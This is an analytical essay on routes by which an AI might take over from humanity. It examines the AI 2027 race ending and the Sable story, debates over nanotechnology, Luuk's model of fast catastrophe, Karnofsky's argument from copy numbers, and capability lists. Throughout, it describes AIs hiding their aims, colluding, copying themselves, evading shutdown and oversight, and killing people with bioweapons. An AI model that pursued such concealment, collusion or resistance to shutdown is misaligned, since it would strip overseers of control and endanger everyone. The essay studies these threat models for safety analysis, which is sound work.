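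Lee objects that people will remain necessary for a small part of almost every job. Binder answers that if people must still do one task in 20, output can grow twentyfold before the economy needs more workers, since everyone can move to the remaining task. This is a good answer about growth, but fast growth could make an AI immensely rich and powerful without making it any less dependent on its workers. An economy twenty times as large would still stop if the people doing an essential task went on strike.

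Binder is more worried about what happens when the last of these tasks no longer needs people. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. His argument is about human rulers, but it applies at least as well to an AI, which would not need human company either.

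### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Two well-known scenarios describe in detail how an AI might get through the period when it still depends on human labour. AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee must decide whether to keep using an AI that may be working against it. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue.

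In "AI 2027", a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, the company OpenBrain spends almost two years automating its own research before robots play any part. AI makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. By September, a model called Agent-4 does research better than any person, has its own goals and manages the company's cybersecurity. It doesn't need to escape, because people will keep giving it responsibility as long as it seems trustworthy.

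The later steps run as follows:

1. **November 2027.** Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 persuades the committee to give it more autonomy, mainly by being useful and by pointing out that China is only a few months behind.
2. **December 2027.** Senior politicians and military leaders talk to Agent-5 for hours every day. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it goes on working through existing institutions. The authors call this probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future.
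3. **2028.** The US and China each fear the other's weapons and set up special zones where AI plans the factories. Unemployed people move there for very high salaries, and Agent-5 guides them through every detail of construction by phone and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.
4. **2029.** The American and Chinese AI systems, which have secretly come to terms, persuade their governments to replace them with a joint successor. People realise that they are obsolete, though leaders still go through the motions of leading.
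5. **Mid-2030.** The successor finds people in the way of its expansion and kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Drones kill the survivors.

*AI 2027* gives the heading "Takeover" to 2030, but by its own account the point of no return comes more than two years earlier, before mass production of robots has begun. During 2028 the AI, Agent-5, relies on people for construction work and keeps them working through salaries, good advice and delegated authority. It uses almost no coercion, apart from a possible case of blackmail. *AI 2027* adds that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

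The robots arrive implausibly fast by present standards. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world now makes about 17,000 humanoid robots a year. A million a month is about 700 times that rate, or between nine and ten doublings. The comparison is rough because the zones make many kinds of robots and a superintelligence runs the zones, whereas Binder assumes no superintelligence. But even if the robots took until the mid-2030s, the order of events could stay the same. People would work for the AI for longer and have more time to find out what it intended.

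The claim about December 2027 is harder to assess because nobody in the story seriously tries to switch off Agent-5 in 2028, so we never learn what would stop them. The AI has no robot army yet. It is protected because the officials who could order a shutdown trust it and now find it very hard to work without it. AI 2027's summary says only that the AI has captured the government so thoroughly that a shutdown is very unlikely.

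### The Sable story

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, an AI belonging to a fictional company called Galvanic. At first, nobody puts Sable in charge of anything important. It secretly runs copies of itself outside the company's control, then acquires money and computing power, and persuades or pays people to do things for it.

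Sable doesn't immediately make itself as intelligent as it can, because it can't be sure that a much smarter successor would share its goals. It also doesn't kill everyone at this stage, because it still needs people to run the industry that keeps it going. So it causes a pandemic that does great damage but leaves a working society. The survivors turn to AI for treatments and give it more computing power, and AI-controlled robots take over the work of people who have died. Much later, Sable becomes superintelligent and develops technology that makes people unnecessary. The remaining people die as it uses up the planet's resources.

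| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| What precedes control | Automated AI research, the trust of officials, delegated authority | Escape, hidden copies, money, human helpers |
| Why people keep working | High pay, useful advice and fear of a rival country | They don't know that Sable exists, and later they need AI to treat the disease |
| When robots arrive | In large numbers during 2028, after people have probably lost their last chance | In growing numbers after the pandemic |
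| When people become dispensable | During 2029 | Late in the story, after Sable becomes superintelligent |
| When people die | Almost all at once in mid-2030 | Many in the pandemic, the rest at the end |

Yudkowsky and Soares do not say when Sable wins control. It never holds an office, and its power grows as people's ability to resist declines. But both Sable and Agent-5 gain decisive advantages while people still do most of the physical work, and both keep people alive until they no longer need human labour. Sable needs more skill at concealment because it has to hide its existence, while Agent-5 only has to hide its aims.

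The two stories are weak evidence that such a plan would work, since their outcomes are invented. They are more useful for showing which of the workers' three needs the AI would have to deny them. In both stories, that need is knowledge. The construction workers in *AI 2027* could walk out in 2028, and the engineers who survive Sable's pandemic could shut down its power, but neither group sees a reason to.

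Neither story has an AI openly ruling people who want to be rid of it and whose work it still needs. An AI whose aims became public in mid-2028 would have to rule this way, and it would need to find enough people willing to guard the others.

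## Must nanotechnology or other new physical technology come first?

Sable and Agent-5 both depend on human workers for much of their stories. In many earlier scenarios, the AI skips this period by inventing a technology that makes workers unnecessary almost at once, usually molecular nanotechnology. The engineer Eric Drexler championed this idea, which is more ambitious than most research called nanotechnology. He imagined molecular-scale factories with tiny belts, gears and arms that would build objects molecule by molecule. A factory that could build almost anything could also build a copy of itself. If each factory took a day to copy itself (an illustrative figure), one factory would become more than a billion in a month.

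The scenario in *AGI Ruin*, in which everyone on Earth falls over dead, relies on nanotechnology. Yudkowsky called it a lower bound on what a powerful AI could do, so nanotechnology is only one possible means.

### A weapon and a workforce

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* explains why nanotechnology once seemed indispensable. An AI could develop it in secret within weeks, then strike before anyone could retaliate. Nanomachines would do the work that people had done, and would also provide much better computers than today's chips, which would keep the AI ahead of its rivals.

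Nanotechnology served two main purposes in these stories, defeating people and replacing their labour, and an AI would need these at different times. If the AI relies on a new weapon to win control, it must have the weapon first. It doesn't need a replacement for human industry until human industry stops, which might be decades after the takeover if people survive it. When one invention serves both purposes, the AI needs it before the takeover, which can make it seem that the AI needs all of nanotechnology to win.

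An AI could use something else for either job. The post asks readers to imagine a world in which nanotechnology doesn't work and no AI can have an IQ above 1,000. Many people think that nanotechnology and superintelligence are both unlikely, so a scenario that needs both seems even less likely. The post argues that even without either, an AI that had secretly taken over one country could defeat the rest with robots and kinds of weapons that already exist.

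The post concludes that an AI that wants to rule a planet without people needs an industry that runs without them. Nanotechnology would be best, but ordinary robots would be enough. The title slightly overstates the argument, because the post concedes that an AI indifferent to its own survival could kill everyone without robots.

The conclusion seems right, but the schedule seems too short. The post says that the robot industry might take about a year to build and would have to grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy. If the country begins with 5% of the world economy and its industry doubles every year, as Binder's calculation allows for an economy that is already automated, it would need more than four years to match the present world economy. The post also says that hiding an industry of that size could be difficult. Without nanotechnology, the AI's plan would therefore take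 longer and be harder to keep secret, which matters if another AI or a suspicious government could act first.

### What happened when people tried to build it

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, investigated how far the research had got. The author, a computational physicist who writes under that name, found that a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration had made a serious attempt in the early 2000s. Its plan had four steps:

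1. Place atoms on a diamond surface by mechanical force.
2. Use the method to build complex structures under a program's control.
3. Run many such assemblers at once.
4. Build a factory that could make many products, including another factory.

The group expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have factories on sale by 2030. Nearly all its members worked on theory. One of their papers simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Since friction doesn't work on single atoms, the tool has to bond with the carbon atoms and then break the bond to release them. In the simulation, the tool with a germanium tip pulled the atoms back up four times out of five, and the one with a silicon tip did so every time. The paper also reported that two tools would stick together if their tips met.

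The only experimental team in the group, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few blurred images of its surface. It needed clearer images to tell whether an atom had landed in the right place. The team then moved to silicon, where it built a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration never placed even a few carbon atoms on diamond, and it seems to have ended in the early 2010s.

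titotal guessed that at the current rate of research, molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all. Advocates have a poor record of predicting its arrival: Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that it would come no later than 2010. But people's slow progress is only weak evidence about what a much larger and cleverer workforce could do, and titotal's main estimate for AI covered only about the next decade and assumed no intelligence explosion.

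### The exchange between titotal and Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo replied that the important question was whether a million superintelligences could develop nanotechnology within a few years, because if it took them ten years or more, they would probably have better ways of taking over. He guessed there was a 50% chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only about a 5% chance that it would consist of diamond-like material.

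titotal was more than 95% confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria was possible, but still doubted that an AI could invent it in a few years. If the AI relied on people in a laboratory, the work would go at a human pace. If it wanted to do without people, it would first need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build and which would probably take more than a few years.

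Kokotajlo thought that the AI would do the thinking and use people only for manual work, so the work could go faster than human research. He thought an automated laboratory might take less than a year, and no more than a few years, if the superintelligences had "an obedient human nation of servants". titotal objected that someone in the obedient nation would warn the outside world, and asked why an AI that could control people's minds well enough to prevent that would need nanotechnology.

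An AI that commands a nation already has territory, power stations and an army. A takeover route is circular if the AI needs nanotechnology to win control and needs control to develop nanotechnology. The AI could avoid this circularity by using one country's laboratories to prepare for a conflict with the others, or companies could build automated laboratories for their own reasons and give the AI access to them. Either way, the AI needs substantial access or authority before the new technology exists.

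titotal also called it a "very wild claim" that a million superintelligences would probably exist by 2030. The claim looks less wild now that Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, though such a researcher need not be superintelligent in every field. titotal's doubt that the superintelligences would all cooperate is harder to settle with a date.

Kokotajlo admitted that he had invented his 50% figure and thought titotal had invented some numbers too. He proposed spreading the uncertainty over many orders of magnitude of research effort. For example, one could give the first tenfold increase over all research so far a 5% chance of being enough, the next tenfold increase 5% of the remaining probability, and so on. After *n* tenfold increases, the chance of success would be 1 − 0.95^*n*.

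On these figures, a millionfold increase would have only a 26% chance of being enough, and reaching 50% would take about 14 tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase had a 10% chance instead, a millionfold increase would have a 47% chance. The chance also depends on what increases. A million superintelligences might do a million times as much thinking but only a hundred times as many experiments, and if experiments are the constraint, the hundredfold figure applies.

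#### Does it matter if nanotechnology comes after the takeover?

Later in the discussion, the physicist said that the exercise was pointless unless the AI could develop nanotechnology before taking over. Kokotajlo disagreed, saying that he had neither assumed nor argued that nanotechnology had to come first. He thought superintelligences were more likely to develop it at some point while still on Earth than to develop it before a takeover. The physicist answered that the question was whether AI could use nanotechnology to defeat humanity, and that nanotechnology invented afterward might be interesting but had no bearing on that question.

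If an AI is to win a conflict using nanotechnology as a weapon, it must have the technology first, so anyone who proposes this route has to explain how the AI would get it in time. Evidence that development would take decades counts heavily against this route.

Kokotajlo is right that the same evidence does not count against takeover in general, since an AI might win by other means and invent nanotechnology ten years later. But "no bearing" is true only of how control is won. The later invention might let the AI replace human workers, and so might affect whether people survive.

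Ben Snodin, who keeps a database on extreme risks from advanced nanotechnology, commented on titotal's post that the technology would probably come relatively late even if AI greatly accelerated research, though it might still come soon in absolute terms. If he is right, an AI would probably have other powerful technologies first, and some of them might be enough for a takeover.

### Luuk's six conditions

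An argument about experiments need not be limited to nanotechnology. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, asks what would have to be true for a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe quickly by any means. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, uses "fast" for anything from minutes to a couple of weeks and "slow" for months to years. He sets out six conditions:

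- **T1:** A superintelligent agent exists.
- **T2:** It either has the knowledge it needs already (T2a) or lacks some of it (T2b).
- **T3:** If it lacks knowledge, it acquires it quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- **T4:** It turns knowledge into control over critical systems quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
- **T5:** Enough knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe.
- **T6:** It uses that ability quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

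A fast catastrophe follows if T1, T4a, T5 and T6a all hold and the agent either has the knowledge already or acquires it quickly.

Luuk derives three routes from these conditions. In the first, a system capable of causing a catastrophe already exists, and the agent only has to get past a narrow barrier to reach it. In the second, everything the agent needs is digital, so it can learn by trial and error at computer speed. In the third, the agent has to invent new physical technology. Luuk argues that this can't be fast, because experiments with physical materials take time however clever the experimenter is. He compares a superintelligence to Archimedes, who was brilliant but could not have discovered relativity without the instruments and observations of the next two thousand years.

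If Luuk is right, the routes that don't need new physical technology could open sooner after a superintelligence appears. But he presents his conditions as sufficient for a fast catastrophe, not necessary for every catastrophe, so his argument doesn't rule out a slow one. A takeover that depended on three years of laboratory work would count as slow, and so would nearly everything in *AI 2027*.

#### What intelligence saves

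Luuk measures intelligence by how well an agent chooses which hypothesis to test. In his model, an agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability *b* and otherwise picks at random. If a share *r* of all the hypotheses are productive, its chance of choosing a productive one is *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*. The ratio between two agents' chances gives the speed-up from greater intelligence:

*M* = [*b*₁ + (1 − *b*₁)*r*] / [*b*₂ + (1 − *b*₂)*r*].

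Suppose one agent has *b*₁ = 0.9, another has *b*₂ = 0.1, and one hypothesis in ten is productive. The better agent succeeds on 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 91% of its tests and the other on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, so the better agent makes discoveries about 4.8 times as fast. If a test takes a week, the better agent makes a discovery every 1.1 weeks on average, and the other every 5.3 weeks. If a test takes a year, the speed-up is the same, but even the better agent takes an average of 1.1 years to make each discovery.

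The speed-up from greater intelligence disappears when every hypothesis is productive, because choosing well no longer matters. It approaches *b*₁/*b*₂, or nine in this example, as productive hypotheses become very rare. Luuk points out that this is a problem for predictions of very rapid invention. If the remaining problems are easy, a superintelligence has little advantage over ordinary researchers, and if they are hard, it probably has to run slow experiments.

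### The simulation

Luuk tested these ideas in a simulation with 100 real hypotheses. An agent could test some of them only after confirming others, as a researcher may need one discovery to make the next. Most scenarios also included dead-end decoys, up to nine for every real hypothesis. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. In two scenarios, ten important hypotheses also needed authorization, which made their tests take 20 times as long in the digital case and 5 times in the physical case.

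Luuk ran six scenarios 100 times at each of five levels of intelligence, for a total of 3,000 runs. He recorded how long each agent took to make all the discoveries it could. The table gives the average times for an ordinary agent (*b* = 0.1), a superintelligent one (*b* = 0.9) and a perfect one that always chooses the best available hypothesis.

| Scenario | Ordinary | Superintelligent | Perfect | Speed-up from ordinary to superintelligent |
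|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in hand, no decoys | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in hand, with decoys | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorizations | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorizations | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

The perfect agent took 902 units of time in the physical scenario and 9.4 in the digital one. This gap comes mainly from Luuk's choice to make each physical test take 100 times as long, since the perfect agent needed about nine tests' worth of time in both scenarios. The simulation doesn't measure how much slower physical research is in reality.

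In the table, a superintelligent agent avoids nearly all the wasted tests, so decoys hardly slow it down, but it still has to run the tests that lead to discoveries. A perfect agent was only 2% to 12% faster than a superintelligent one, so once an agent chooses tests well, only shorter or fewer tests would help it much.

#### The effect of authorizations

Mandatory authorization made the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long in the digital scenario, but the ordinary agent only 1.6 times as long. Luuk concludes that such delays slow intelligent agents disproportionately because they waste little time on anything else. The superintelligent agent also leaves the slow tests that require authorization until last, so it has no other work to do during them.

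The conclusion is correct about proportions, but the superintelligent agent was delayed by 41 units of time and the ordinary agent by 56. The superintelligent agent also remained almost three times as fast. For people who hope to notice a dangerous project and stop it, the length of the delay matters more than the ratio.

The agent in the simulation always waits for permission and always gets it. A real AI might deceive the person who gives permission or find a way around the check, and a real official might refuse. Luuk accepts that if every complex system has a flaw that gives access to critical functions, and a superintelligence can always find it, restrictions on access are ultimately futile. He replies that whether such a flaw exists, and the AI's chance of using it before people respond, depend on the particular system and not on superintelligence alone.

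### What a fixed time per test leaves out

The simulated agent tests one hypothesis at a time, but laboratories often test many at once. Suppose that a technology needs ten discoveries in sequence, that each has 100 candidate solutions, and that each test takes a week. A single workbench might need 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, to test everything. A hundred workbenches could finish in ten weeks, and so could one workbench if the AI always picked the right candidate first. An AI with enough equipment might therefore make rapid progress without being superintelligent.

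Luuk answers the objection about parallel tests by pointing out that more workbenches would not shorten the ten weeks, because each discovery depends on the one before. He adds that an AI would need a great deal of permission and money to run so many experiments. So before it can have the new technology by this route, the AI probably needs access to a large laboratory, which is harder to hide than a small one.

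Tests can also become shorter. A better microscope might show directly what researchers now infer from months of indirect experiments. Luuk replies that the AI would have to develop and check the new instrument first, but he accepts that later tests could be much faster and that his simulation does not capture this. A real experiment may also provide evidence about many hypotheses, while a test in the simulation only confirms or rejects one.

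Simulation is the most important omission. If an AI could predict the result of an experiment by computer, part of the physical route would run at digital speed. titotal doubts that calculation could replace experiment, because the equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly and the approximations researchers use instead scale poorly. A good quantum-chemistry calculation can take days or weeks on a large computer. Simulations can also disagree. In a later simulation, the germanium tool left the carbon atoms in place every time, rather than one time in five as in the earlier one, and no experiment has shown which was right.

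Still, an AI could save a lot of time without eliminating experiments. If better simulation reduced a hundred candidates to five, the AI could run a twentieth as many tests and use the results to correct the simulation. Kokotajlo was unsure whether the main constraint would be data to fit the simulations or computing power to run them.

### How hard is the technology to build?

Many forecasts skip the question of how much research a technology requires. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) distinguishes two claims behind predictions that nanotechnology will arrive soon after AI research is automated. The first, which the essay presents as quite plausible, is that AI systems will quickly become far better than human experts. The second is that enough such systems could build almost anything within a few years. Cotra, for example, has written that molecular nanotechnology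 or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light would probably come a year or two into the process.

Epoch AI's complaint about this view is that almost nobody has done the calculation. It does not say that the view is wrong, or that physical work will necessarily be the bottleneck. People have thought hard about how capable AI will be, but much less about how difficult particular technologies are. Forecasts of economic growth don't fill the gap, since an economy could grow a hundredfold without anyone learning how to make a nanofactory.

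The essay proposes that a researcher define one technology precisely, state assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies run and what equipment they control, and then estimate the time or resources needed. The only public example Epoch AI could think of is Binder's work on a simple solar power system that robots could build, which he found could double in size within weeks.

This kind of analysis might have made the exchange about nanotechnology more productive. Kokotajlo and his critic never specified what the nanofactory had to do, how many laboratories the AI controlled, or whether it had to work in secret. The critic suggested modelling a more realistic case, such as an AI that blackmails the dictator of a small country into starting a research programme. Kokotajlo liked the idea, but neither of them had the energy to build the model.

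Detailed engineering forecasts sometimes succeed. Epoch AI recounts that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid fuels could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one reached it, and that Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years in advance. Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose successful examples. These examples also show how long the physical work can take after someone has the right idea, although an AI with many workers and factories might shorten that time considerably.

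### Proteins: faster design, the same laboratory

Recent work on proteins offers some evidence about design and testing. Proteins carry out most of the functions in living cells, and some researchers see biology as a more promising basis for molecular machines than diamond because cells already copy themselves. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that general-purpose AI models could design new protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code, a task for which scientists usually rely on specialized models.

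The company Onava made and tested some of the designs. In the first round, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, and specialized models supplied the sequences and chose the candidates. Of the 322 candidates, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, and the number of successes per target ranged from one to 18. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares the 10.9% success rate with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model.

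The models did better when they started from proteins that already worked. In the second round, according to 凤凰网, they redesigned the parts of small antibodies that attach to a target, and 128 of 182 new versions attached. They also wrote new sequences for parts of five medical antibodies, and 179 of 272 versions still attached. Modifying a working protein is apparently still much easier for these models than inventing one.

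The results show that a general-purpose model can now propose hundreds of plausible designs before any laboratory work, without specialist training. But 287 of the 322 new proteins showed no sign of attaching, and people found out which ones by making them. In earlier work with the company Retro Biosciences, OpenAI said that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value because better scores may not mean greater usefulness in practice. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) likewise said that AI has progressed more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology requires laboratory work.

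The protein tests also show the weakness of Luuk's one-at-a-time model. Onava tested hundreds of candidates in one round, so a low success rate did not mean hundreds of successive delays. But for a medicine, attaching to the target is only an early stage. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary of the announcement, notes that tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later. Some of these depend on how a living body responds over time, which extra lab capacity does not speed up.

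An AI developing a new weapon could skip safety tests, but it would want to confirm that the weapon worked before attacking, since a failure would alert people. It would have to do this testing before it had control, and probably in secret. An AI that had already won and wanted new technology to replace human industry could experiment openly, in every laboratory it controlled.

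## Must superintelligence come first, or would strong digital skills be enough?

An AI that could not count on new physical technology would have to take over using digital skills, such as writing software, breaking into networks, making money online and dealing with people remotely. Writers disagree about how strong these skills would need to be, and so about whether the AI would have to become superintelligent first.

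In Bostrom's four phases, the AI becomes superintelligent early and wins because people cannot predict or match its plans. In the opposite order, AIs about as capable as skilled people win through their numbers and the positions they hold, and build a superintelligence later or not at all. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, also becomes superintelligent only late. If even one route without early superintelligence would work, then not every takeover requires superintelligence first.

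The word "superintelligence" causes some confusion here because it can also apply to a group. Bostrom's book describes a "collective superintelligence" as a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A few hundred million cooperating human-level AIs might qualify, even though a developer who tested them one at a time would find no superhuman abilities.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

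Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues for a route without superintelligence in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He agrees that an AI with vastly superhuman abilities could win, but thinks the danger doesn't depend on them. He also sets aside the question of motive. He asks readers to suppose that, for some odd reason, people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and then considers whether those systems would succeed. His argument runs roughly as follows:

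1. An AI can do more or less any intellectual work that a person could do remotely from a computer, but no better than a person.
2. Developing such an AI costs far more than running it, so its developer can run hundreds of millions of copies almost at once.
3. The copies earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each machine. Their population could reach billions.
4. They coordinate with one another against people.
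5. They obtain at least one place where people can't shut them down.
6. From there, they gather enough resources to overpower everyone else.

Karnofsky compares AIs to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about such people even if they could never set foot on Earth.

#### How many copies?

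Karnofsky took his figures from an earlier forecast by Cotra, which used estimates of the brain's computing power as one of its guides. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 calculations and that running one copy would take 10^14 calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then run a single copy for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years.

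Equivalently, it could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The number that could run at once also depends on how long the training took. If it took three months, the developer's machines could run about 1.3 billion copies at once.

The result is very sensitive to its assumptions. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, and that the training run is ten times as large as she expected to be feasible by 2036, the date he uses. Using her estimate of running compute reduces the total to about 32 million copies for a year, and using the smaller training run as well reduces it to about 3 million. Karnofsky says that using all of her central estimates would strengthen his point but also put the date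 later. Three million experts who never slept would still be a formidable organisation, but they could hardly rival the whole human population until they had multiplied.

#### Would they act together?

A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so rival systems will keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power doesn't help if the AIs all have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate with one another. The relevant comparison is then between the AIs' total numbers and resources and humanity's.

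This reply assumes that the AIs would all act together, which the objection denies. If three developers each ran 100 million copies and only one developer's AIs rebelled, the rebels would face 200 million other AIs as well as humanity. Copies of a single model have had the same training, so they probably have the same goals. Models from different companies might not, and one of them could benefit from reporting the others if people rewarded it. The American and Chinese systems in *AI 2027* do make a deal, but the plot requires it, so it is little evidence that real systems would.

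#### Money and a safe place

Karnofsky thinks that each copy might have the skills of a well-paid scientist, programmer or trader, and that together they could build a "virtual economy" as large as the human one. Their earnings might grow more slowly than their numbers, since hundreds of millions of identical experts would compete for work. AIs have also done badly in early attempts to earn money. Wiblin (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, given $5,000, four days and internet access, made no money in any of four runs. Andon Labs put another AI in charge of a San Francisco shop, where it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Both experiments used models from the first half of 2026, which newer ones have since surpassed.

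Most AI hardware is in a few locations, which people could attack or switch off. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would need a safe place, which he calls an "AI headquarters", to run servers and factories without interference. Human allies might own it, or a government might shelter it. With enough weapons and allies, the AIs could make people hesitate to attack, as many small countries do today. People might also remain unsure for a long time how serious the threat was.

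On this route, the AIs must first obtain a secure headquarters, which looks like the hardest step. They must go from complete dependence on human-owned machines to safety from attack while people still control nearly all the hardware and power. Karnofsky admits that the possibility of a shutdown would make things harder for them, but he expects a large population of AIs to find some way around it. He gives examples of how they might, which he calls speculative.

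People could also decide to run very few human-level AIs. Karnofsky thinks that might be even more dangerous in some ways, because computers would sit idle, which he describes with Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that got loose could rent computing power through human allies and multiply with little competition. But it would have to do far more on its own than an AI in the main version of the argument, where developers run hundreds of millions of copies for profit and the AI doesn't have to copy itself until somebody tries to switch it off.

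The evidence that models can copy themselves without help is mixed. Uuk and colleagues found two relevant studies, both from 2025. In one, models copied themselves under favourable conditions, but in the other they fell short on some of the separate tasks needed to copy themselves in the real world.

Karnofsky makes a good case that AIs could win without superintelligence if nearly all of them were on the same side. If their loyalties were divided, some of them could help defend people.

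### What several years of near-human AI would change

Some AI safety researchers expect AIs of roughly human ability to exist for several years before any superintelligence does. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world very different from the one in Bostrom's story, where a single machine surpasses everyone while society has changed little.

The history of game-playing programs gives this view some support. Chess programs played respectably in the 1960s but took about 40 years to become far better than any person. Go programs made similar progress in about eight years. But AI systems may soon do most of the work of improving AI, which chess programs never did. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems find software improvements that produce better AI systems, which then find further improvements. The paper adds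 that shortages of computing power and difficulty fitting AI into real research work could slow the loop.

The length of the interval depends on whether each improvement makes the next one quicker. Suppose that superintelligence is ten doublings of ability away from near-human AI, and that the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, the interval lasts about two years. If they all take a year, it lasts ten. If each takes 20% longer than the last because good ideas are running out, it lasts about 26. (These numbers are illustrative.)

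#### How the interval could help people

People would have much clearer evidence that AI was dangerous, and could use near-human AIs to strengthen computer security and work on alignment. They could also learn from AIs that misbehaved but were too weak to do much harm.

How much people learned would depend on the level of ability at which AIs begin to plot against them and the level at which a plot could succeed. If AIs begin plotting long before they could win, people can study failed plots and test remedies. If AIs could win long before they are inclined to plot, people have very capable and trustworthy helpers in the meantime. People get neither benefit if the two levels are close together, or if AIs improve so fast that they pass both within weeks.

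Defenders of the classic story doubt that remedies from the safe period would work on an AI capable of taking over. Such an AI would differ from every AI that people have tested, probably in many ways at once, and nobody can safely test it by giving it a real opportunity to take over. The critics answer that a difference between test and reality doesn't always cause failure, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

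Safety depends largely on whether all the remedies must work or only one. Suppose people have developed six, each with a two-in-three chance of still working against an AI strong enough to win. The chance of staying safe is (2/3)^6, or about 9%, if all six must work, and 1 − (1/3)^6, or about 99.9%, if one is enough. These figures are illustrative and assume that the remedies fail independently, but an AI clever enough to defeat one would probably have a better than average chance against the rest.

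#### How it could help the AI

Karnofsky expects companies to use near-human AIs throughout the economy, including in high-level decisions, and perhaps to put them in charge of robots and military equipment. If a superintelligence arrived years later, AIs would already have much of the access it needed.

It matters whether defence improves faster than attack, which Chan and colleagues consider an open question. If AI gets good at predicting attacks before it gets good at helping people build weapons, automated research makes people safer. But safety research may be harder to speed up than other AI research, because success is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Governments and other institutions take years to respond to a new technology, and faster research won't necessarily make them quicker.

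### Three lists of early capabilities

If an AI could take control without superintelligence, it would still need some smaller set of abilities. Bengio and colleagues list seven in the *International AI Safety Report*, but they say the list is not exhaustive and that experts disagree on the exact combination or level an AI would need. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, has a different list. Uuk and colleagues drew their list from published accounts of how people might lose control of AI.

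| Capability | Bengio and colleagues | *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting and planning independently | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deception or evading oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Awareness of its own situation | Yes | – | Yes |
| Copying itself | Yes | – | Yes |
| Working out what people believe and intend | Yes | – | – |
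| Gaining money and computing power | – | Yes | – |
| Cyberattacks | – | Yes | – |
| AI research | – | Yes | – |
| Resisting shutdown | – | – | Yes |

Some of the differences are smaller than they look. Bengio and colleagues don't list hacking separately, but they discuss offensive abilities as a way for an AI to stop people from regaining control. Uuk and colleagues also include two ways training can give an AI unintended goals, but these help explain why it might attempt a takeover rather than how it could succeed.

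A capability is a common requirement only if no route to takeover would work without it, so its presence on all three lists isn't enough to show that it is required. Persuasion appears on all three, for example, but an AI could pay people instead. Uuk and colleagues treat their properties as necessary contributors to a loss of control, but add that no validated model specifies how they combine.

### Hacking

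An AI could use hacking to gain access that people haven't given it. An AI that already runs important systems has less need to hack, and one that doesn't might find people willing to give it access. Hacking is therefore not always necessary, though it may be essential for an AI that starts with no access and no human helpers.

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures this ability with "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. In April 2026, according to the institute, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

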